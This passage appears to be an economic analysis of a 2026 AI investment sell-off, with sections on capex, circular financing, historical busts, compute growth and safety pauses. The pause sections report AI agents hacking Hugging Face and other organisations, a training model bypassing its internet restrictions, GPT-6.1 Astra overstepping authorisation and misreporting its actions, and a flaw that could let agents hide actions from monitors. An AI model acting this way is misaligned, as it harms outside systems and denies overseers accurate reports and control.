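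If outside money stops, a company without savings must cut its capex by the share that money funded. Third-quarter results give a fair estimate of that share for the hyperscalers. Finance.ua, summarising a Financial Times report, puts Amazon's capex at $75.8 billion and its free cash flow at −$33.5 billion.

| Company | Position in autumn 2026 | If outside money stopped and savings ran out |
|---|---|---|
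| Microsoft | $18.6 billion of free cash flow in a quarter | No cut needed |
| Meta | $2.1 billion short | Cut capex by about 6% |
| Alphabet | $9.1 billion short | Cut by about 18% |
| Amazon | $33.5 billion short | Cut by about 44% |
| Anthropic | About $230 billion in cash after its listing | Could pay its bills for years |
| OpenAI | Adjusted operating loss larger than its revenue | Could not continue at its present size |

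With these cuts, the four hyperscalers would have spent about $162 billion in the quarter instead of $207 billion, still over 40% more than the $113 billion they spent a year earlier. The companies could fund a very large building programme from their own businesses only if they also stopped paying dividends and buying back shares, and even then the programme could not keep growing at the recent pace.

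Neoclouds, specialist companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out AI computing power, are much more exposed because they have borrowed heavily to buy it. Without new loans, a neocloud that earns $2 billion a year and spends $10 billion on capex would have to cut that spending by 80%. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has a similar problem on a larger scale. According to Finance.ua, SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027.

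### How one company's trouble reaches the others

Circular financing ties these weaker companies to the stronger ones. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reviews 14 such deals made since 2023. Investors put in about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for commitments of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

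Suppose a developer has promised a cloud company $30 billion over several years. The cloud company has borrowed $20 billion against that promise to buy chips, and the chip maker owns $10 billion of the developer's shares. The developer then fails to raise new money and can pay only half of what it promised. Even if every other customer pays on time, the cloud company's contract is now worth $15 billion, less than its loan, so its lender may lose $5 billion. The chip maker's stake in the developer falls in value, and it also loses the cloud company's next order.

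Outsiders cannot easily see how far such losses would spread. The European Central Bank has warned that mutual commitments and shared ownership make AI-related debt more opaque, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI shares fell several times in 2026 and recovered each time, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). In June they fell because Broadcom repeated its long-term AI sales target when investors had hoped for a higher one. The fall that began in October was deeper and lasted longer.

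The Nasdaq composite, an American index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. At the end of the month the four hyperscalers published their results and lost a combined total of nearly $900 billion in market value. Alphabet's shares fell 13%, partly because growth in its search business had slowed. Amazon's fell 7% even though its cloud revenue was up 39%.

The next shock was political. On 3 November, many American voters backed local limits on data centres. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links the slump in tech stocks two days later to those votes. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% that day (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The leading index of American chip companies fell by as much as 11.2%, and AMD by 15% (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). The bank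 UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028.

The Federal Reserve had added to the pressure by raising interest rates for the first time since 2023, and on 25 November new figures showed inflation at 3.8%, nearly twice the Fed's target. That day the Nasdaq-100, which covers the exchange's largest companies outside finance, briefly fell to 20% below its record, the usual threshold for a bear market. It ended the month about 17% below the record, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). Nvidia's long-serving chief executive, Jensen Huang, also resigned in November.

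Most of the figures in the next table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026), which took them from a 27 November note by the Indian broker JM Financial.

| Shares or index | Fall from 2026 peak by late November |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix (memory chips) | About 65% |
| SoftBank (major investor in OpenAI) | About 65% |
| South Korea's Kospi index | 48.5% |
| American chip companies | 40.1% |
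| Taiwan's main index | 23.3% |
| Nasdaq-100 | About 17% |
| S&P 500 | 8.1% |

The companies that sell equipment or finance others fell most, as one would expect if investors mainly doubted that construction would continue. Anthropic's shares also fit this explanation, since they reached a record on 3 December, the day before Nvidia's fell 7.36%, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026). But Anthropic had been trading for only two weeks, and other developers did far worse. In Hong Kong, shares of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu had fallen to about a tenth of their highs, according to City News Service.

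Lenders also became more cautious. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18%, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026), and the cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave reached record levels. CoreWeave's existing interest payments don't change when its bonds lose value, but new borrowing would be very expensive. If capital costs 18% a year, $1 billion of chips that last five years must bring in $320 million a year, compared with $250 million at 8%. A $1 billion building that lasts 20 years must bring in $187 million a year instead of $102 million.

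OpenAI raised money in November, but JM Financial describes the round as smaller and cheaper and considers it the first sign that outside investors may stop funding weaker customers. Access to outside funding matters more than daily share price movements for a company whose costs are about twice its revenue.

### What kept growing

JM Financial concludes that weak earnings did not cause the sell-off. Nvidia beat its own revenue forecast by a record $7.8 billion, SK Hynix's revenue rose 328%, and analysts raised their estimates of TSMC's 2027 earnings by 7% in a month. The broker expected capex at the four largest American cloud companies to grow by 28% in 2027, to $935 billion. Shares in HPE, which makes AI servers, fell 16.3% in a day even though the company had raised its revenue outlook.

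Nvidia's price fell to about 13 times the next year's expected profit, its lowest multiple in five years. In the textbook formula V = c / (r − g), that multiple would imply steady growth of only 2.3% a year if the company paid out all its profit and investors required a 10% return. But a low multiple on record profits more likely means that investors expected those profits to fall at some point.

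These figures are weaker evidence of resilience than they look, because most cover the period before the worst of the sell-off. The hyperscalers' results end in September, and Nvidia's quarter ended on 25 October. The capex plans also rest on contracts signed months or years ago. Still, the autumn shows that a large fall in share prices doesn't stop spending within weeks. The hyperscalers' first guidance for 2027, due in late January, will be a better test of whether the sell-off changed their plans.

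### The IMF's warning

A week after the October record, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had warned of such a fall. Its *Global Financial Stability Report* lists an AI-driven market correction, a jump in government bond yields and cyberattacks as the most important near-term dangers. The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reports that weaker AI investment would remove a source of growth that had offset the cost of war in the Middle East, and that AI-linked shares and debt "now account for a large share of both markets".

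The IMF sees "growing evidence" that AI may need less investment than planned, or that its economic gains may be smaller than investors hope, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. If developers need fewer chips because their methods have improved, chip makers and data-centre owners lose while capability keeps rising, whereas small economic gains would hurt everyone in the cycle.

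The IMF worries most about debt. The hyperscalers' share of the world's investment-grade bond issuance has risen from less than 1% in 2024 to 10% now. Private lenders are another weak point, because many have promised to lend cash on demand. In a crisis, borrowers would ask for that cash just when the lenders were short of money themselves, and other companies would then find it harder to get loans.

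The IMF also tested how banks would cope with a downturn that combined an AI slowdown with trouble in the bond market. Most held up, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, compared with 18% in the previous year's test. MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks* describes these as "pockets of weakness". Because the scenario includes both shocks, the result doesn't show how much damage an AI slowdown would do alone.

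The two shocks could easily arrive together. Higher yields reduce the present value of distant AI profits and of the bonds that investors pledge as collateral. This happened on a small scale in November, when the yield on ten-year US government debt reached 5.04% as AI shares were falling.

A crash would hit households harder now than in 2001. American shares were worth 132% of the country's annual output in 2001 and 226% in January 2026, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). A 20% fall would therefore destroy wealth equal to 45% of output, compared with 26% for the same fall in 2001. If we assume households spend three cents less for every dollar they lose, consumption would drop by 1.4% of output rather than 0.8%.

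The IMF does not predict a crisis. It thinks none of the dangers would threaten financial stability unless existing weaknesses amplified them. According to Bentzien (2026), in *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität*, it also accepts that the core AI companies have so far been profitable, which supports their share prices. Nvidia and the hyperscalers have been profitable, but OpenAI has not.

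### Railways, telecoms and expert systems

Useful technologies have gone through investment busts before. Wang and Chen cite the economist Carlota Perez, who argues that technological revolutions often begin with financial exuberance before businesses learn to use the new technology well. The figures in the table are rounded, and those for expert systems are much rougher than the rest.

| Boom | Investment before and after | Who lost | What the assets did later |
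|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Under £10 million in 1844, £44 million in 1847, roughly £10 million a year by the early 1850s | Shareholders, many of whom still owed payments on their shares | Most lines carried growing traffic for decades |
| US telecoms, around 2000 | Nearly $120 billion in 2000, under $60 billion in 2003 | Shareholders, bondholders and equipment makers | Much of the fibre lay idle, then carried broadband and video |
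| Expert systems, 1980s | Over $1 billion a year by 1985; the market for specialised computers, worth perhaps $500 million, collapsed from 1987 | Start-ups and computer makers | The computers became obsolete, but the methods survived in ordinary software |

British railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850, yet construction spending didn't peak until 1847, at about 7% of national income. Investors had bought shares for a small deposit and had to pay the rest when the company asked for it, so they kept paying after the price collapsed. The length of railway in use roughly tripled between 1843 and 1850, and the network was far more valuable to the country than to the shareholders who had paid for it.

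American telecoms companies depended more on new borrowing, and their spending fell much sooner after share prices peaked in March 2000. They had expected internet traffic to grow faster than it did, and several had laid cables along the same routes. Equipment makers had lent customers money to buy their products. Lucent had promised about $8 billion of such loans and wrote off a large part of what it lent when its customers failed.

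The long contracts behind AI data centres should make a downturn more like the one in railways, with spending continuing for a year or two under earlier commitments. But the contracts sustain spending only if the customers can pay. The neoclouds and OpenAI need to raise new money every year, as the telecoms companies did, and could stop spending just as abruptly if they can't raise it.

JM Financial compares Nvidia's support for its customers, including its guarantees for OpenAI's leases, with the telecoms bust. Nvidia's stakes in private companies alone have grown to $47.9 billion, far more than Lucent promised its customers. But Nvidia can absorb a much larger loss than Lucent could, because its operations earned more than $47.9 billion in the latest quarter, although a crisis among its customers would reduce those earnings.

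Expert systems failed for a different reason. These programs answered questions by applying thousands of rules that engineers had collected from human specialists. Some worked well, including one for checking customers' orders that the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation estimated saved it about $40 million a year. But every new rule could conflict with old ones, so the systems became expensive to maintain and difficult to extend to new kinds of work. Cheaper general-purpose computers could soon run the same software as the specialised machines built for it. Further investment stopped improving capability, and revenue and funding then fell.

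Today's AI has far more users than expert systems did, and its computing capacity is in heavy use, unlike the telecoms companies' fibre. But its equipment ages much faster than railway track or fibre. A glass fibre that lay unused for four years was almost as good as new, and better equipment at each end could make it carry more data. If computing performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, a buyer can match the performance of a four-year-old chip for about a fifth of its original price. Owners of idle AI chips therefore can't wait for demand to catch up for nearly as long as the investors who bought bankrupt telecoms networks could.

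Buildings and power connections would keep their value better than computing equipment, but they account for less of the spending. A crash in AI would leave behind powered sites, a stock of computing equipment that would need replacing within a few years and, if developers kept making progress with the chips they had, better methods.

### What a spending freeze does to compute

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute grew 3.3-fold last year, from 1 unit to 3.3, because companies added 2.3 units. If they keep adding 2.3 units a year, the stock rises to 5.6 units, then 7.9, then 10.2. Growth slows to 1.7-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. If the stock had instead grown 2.5-fold last year, which is closer to the pace in late 2026, growth in the next two years would be 1.6-fold and 1.4-fold, so the starting rate makes little difference.

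Retirements and better chips have a larger effect. The next table assumes that performance per dollar rises by 49% a year in the cases with better chips, and that owners retire a fifth of their existing compute each year in the cases with retirements.

| What happens to purchases | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of compute each year | 1.7 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
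| Same spending, chips improve | 2.0 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| Same amount of compute, with retirements | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| Half as much compute, with retirements | 1.15 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| None, with retirements | 0.8 times | 0.8 times | 0.8 times |

A freeze in spending is therefore much milder than a freeze in purchases of compute, since the same budget buys more compute each year. A fall in spending would also push down chip prices. Halving spending on chips would reduce the number bought by about 38%, given the supply response in the earlier chip example. Nvidia has a further reason to cut prices because it has committed to buying components and unsold chips lose value quickly.

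Compute could therefore keep growing through a bad year, but progress would still slow. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points on the capabilities index. The index gains in the next table depend on whether algorithms keep improving threefold a year during the freeze or slow in proportion to compute.

| | Growth in compute | Index points if algorithms keep their pace | Index points if algorithms slow with compute |
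|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 3.3 times | 15 | 15 |
| First year of freeze | 1.7 times | 11 | 7 |
| Second year | 1.4 times | 9 | 4 |
| Third year | 1.3 times | 9 | 3 |

This calculation assumes that the compute behind the best models grows as fast as the world's total. For a year or two, a developer could avoid part of the slowdown by moving chips from serving free users to research. It could also put more of its compute into a single training run, though that would leave less for experiments.

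*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, supports the more pessimistic column. They model METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, as depending on training compute and algorithms, and assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. Both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they find that AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time could arrive seven years later than if the trend continued.

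Under that rule, the freeze would lengthen the doubling time from four months to nine months in the first year and about 14 in the second. This result assumes that AI research does not accelerate without more compute and that algorithmic progress depends closely on compute. Either assumption could be wrong, and the evidence on the second is mixed. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off by 2030, for example because of shortages of data or energy. A long shortage of money would have much the same effect, but it could end as soon as investors changed their minds.

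## Limits set by governments, developers and the public

A developer can stop a training run even when it has funding and customers, and a government can refuse to connect a new data centre to the grid. How much such a limit slows AI progress depends mainly on who it applies to. Suppose the leading developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops work for three months. The rival catches up after two months and then takes the lead, so the best available model ends up two months behind where it would have been. If every developer stops for three months, the delay is three months.

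### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. A second pause followed in September, when a model in training bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software sent an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

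| What OpenAI held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, before 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the largest run restarted and says some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

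OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have been rising by about 14 points a year, so even if all progress had stopped for those 25 days, the loss would have been about one point. The confidence interval for a single model can span seven points, so a loss that small would be impossible to detect.

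The pauses didn't visibly hurt revenue either. Both fell in the third quarter, when OpenAI's sales rose by nearly half. This is weak evidence that pauses are harmless, because customers were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained. Any lost sales would come later, if a pause delayed or weakened the next model. Work on customer-facing products continued during the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A short training pause could even raise sales for a while if a developer lends its idle research chips to the teams that serve customers.

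OpenAI's operating loss grew even though its sales rose, so its spending must have risen too. A developer that rents chips on long contracts pays for them even when it is not using them for training.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra threatened its sales more directly. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day the news came out, but it doesn't seem to have gained much from the cancellation. Its run rate rose 14% from September to October, about its average monthly growth in the third quarter.

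OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, between two and a half and seven weeks after the cancelled model's planned October launch. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI had planned to keep training the cancelled model's base for later versions, so it did not have to lose the work already done (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*). Fourth-quarter sales will provide the first real evidence of what the cancellation cost.

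Safeguards may have a more lasting effect than a pause, because monitoring continues to use compute every day. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, so a fixed number of chips can do about 17% less of that work (1 / 1.2 ≈ 0.83). If this overhead applied to all of a developer's compute, and that compute was growing 2.5-fold a year, it would set the developer back by about ten weeks. The real delay is smaller, since OpenAI doesn't monitor everything in this way.

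### Why rivals don't always take over

Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The two companies' pauses came within weeks of each other, so each lost less ground than it would have by pausing alone.

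This was partly luck. In mid-August Anthropic still insisted that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had also dropped an earlier commitment to stop training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). When OpenAI released the delayed GPT-6 Astra in September, Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the same week, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports.

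Even a pause that applies to every developer can delay progress by less than the length of the pause. If chip deliveries continue during a three-month pause, compute that grows 2.5-fold a year will be about a quarter larger by the end. Developers can then recover some of the lost time by restarting with bigger training runs and better-tested methods. A limit on chips or data centers would prevent this buildup of compute.

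### Data centres that can't get permission

Texas has paused grid approvals for data centres, and in November voters in many parts of the United States backed local limits on building them. These measures make it harder to turn investment into computing capacity. UBS estimates that construction pauses threaten about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028.

How long a pause in approvals delays a site depends on what else the site is waiting for. Suppose a building takes 24 months to finish and its grid connection takes 15. A six-month pause pushes the connection to 21 months, and the data centre still opens on time. If the connection would have taken 30 months, the pause pushes it to 36, and the data centre opens six months late. Sites that already have approval aren't delayed, and they become more valuable because new competitors can't get connected.

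Developers can get around a local limit by building in another state or country, or by generating their own electricity, as xAI did in Memphis when it installed gas turbines before its grid connection was ready. Both options take time and money, and turbines can also meet local opposition. Moving becomes less useful as more places adopt limits.

Suppose the limits cut the world's new capacity by 30% and none of the lost capacity moves elsewhere. A stock that would have grown from 100 to 250 units in a year would then reach only 205, putting it about 11 weeks behind. A second year of 30% cuts to planned additions would widen the gap to about 16 weeks. These delays are longer than OpenAI's pauses, and they affect every developer that needs the sites.

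The hyperscalers' latest accounts end in September, before the votes, so they can't show whether the votes affected spending. The next few sets may not show it either, because most data centres opening in 2027 had their land and power well before the votes, and companies will keep paying for them.

### Chips that can't go to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Its revenue still rose that quarter, from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion, because buyers elsewhere wanted more of its other chips.

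By August 2025 the US government had agreed to license sales of the H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Donald Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% share. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

When chip factories are full, a ban on exports to China mostly changes who gets the chips. Other buyers take the ones Chinese buyers would have bought, so the world's total compute hardly changes. The ban therefore slows the feedback loop in China and may slightly speed it up elsewhere.

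Chinese developers have offset part of the loss through efficiency. DeepSeek trained the model that unsettled investors in early 2025 on the H800, another of Nvidia's weakened chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was access to advanced chips, never money. The controls also haven't stopped Chinese companies such as Tencent from spending heavily. Cheap Chinese models are among the reasons given for Anthropic's slower growth. We can't tell from this how strong those models would be with unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips.

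Restrictions on chip-making equipment are harder to offset. The Dutch government has kept ASML from exporting its most advanced lithography machines to China since 2019, and no other company makes them. Chinese manufacturers have to get more out of older machines or spend years developing their own.

### European powers over release and use

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to document their general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these requirements. It can demand information, test a model, impose fines and, in serious cases, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

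The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a fast-growing company, that cap can be very low relative to current revenue. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could be at most about $138 million, less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter. An order to withdraw a model would be a much stronger threat, because it would stop European sales of that model.

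The Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, wherever the company trains its models. A developer that complies therefore doesn't lose European customers to a foreign rival that ignores the rules. But a developer can withhold a model from Europe and release it everywhere else, as Meta did in 2024 with versions of Llama that could interpret images. This delays access for European users without slowing training.

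OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales kept growing quickly in the quarter when the Commission's powers took effect. Two months is too short to judge enforcement, and most of those sales were outside the Commission's jurisdiction. Regulators can also restrict use directly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check.

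### When caution brings in customers

A company can gain more from a cautious AI agent than from one that is more capable by most measures, because a single unauthorised action can cost more than the agent saves. Suppose an agent completes 950 of every 1,000 tasks and each one saves $50, for a total of $47,500. If one task in 1,000 ends in an unauthorised action that costs $100,000, the company loses an average of $52,500. A more cautious agent that completes only 900 tasks saves $45,000. If it oversteps once in 10,000 tasks, the expected damage is $10,000 per 1,000 tasks, and the company gains $35,000.

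OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily on difficult tasks, but it was also more likely to carry on without permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. OpenAI also warned users of GPT-6 Astra that its safety checks might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Customers can't easily tell which models are safer. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. If buyers can't tell whether a model is safer or only does well in its developer's own tests, they won't pay much extra for safety, and developers will earn too little from restraint.

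Restraint may also help a developer keep its staff. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of its researchers would have left without the August pause.

### Should developers slow down?

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for a slower pace that month.

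The case for pacing is that safety work takes time. In September, OpenAI had AI agents attack its strengthened defences, and the agents escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. Engineers can repair such flaws once they find them, but a faster cycle leaves less time to do both before a stronger model arrives. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defines pacing as giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay.

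Competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. A developer that does so loses sales, but if it causes an accident, much of the harm falls on others. OpenAI, for instance, has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Even if every developer would prefer to move more slowly, each has reason to keep going until the others agree to slow down too. Freedman expects market pressure to help decide how long voluntary restraint lasts.

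Trump opposes slowing down, and the best argument for his position is competition with China. If American developers wait and Chinese ones don't, the leading models will come from companies that no American rule or agreement covers. The delay would then add little safety and leave the United States with less influence over any later agreement. Delay also hurts defenders against cyberattacks. During the September pause, OpenAI's models helped find a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in much of the web's software. If attackers are going to have models this strong, it is better for defenders to have them first. A slowdown would also deprive people of whatever AI could have contributed to medicine and science in that time.

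Much of this dispute depends on how long the delay is. If China is about four months behind, as Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models (many of them Chinese) suggests, pauses of 11 days or two weeks don't endanger the American lead, and competition with China is a poor reason to refuse them. A unilateral halt of a year would endanger it. Longer delays would need Chinese participation and a way for each side to check that the other had stopped. Inspectors can count chips and large data centres more easily than they can observe experiments, but they can't tell from a count whether the chips are serving customers or training the next model.
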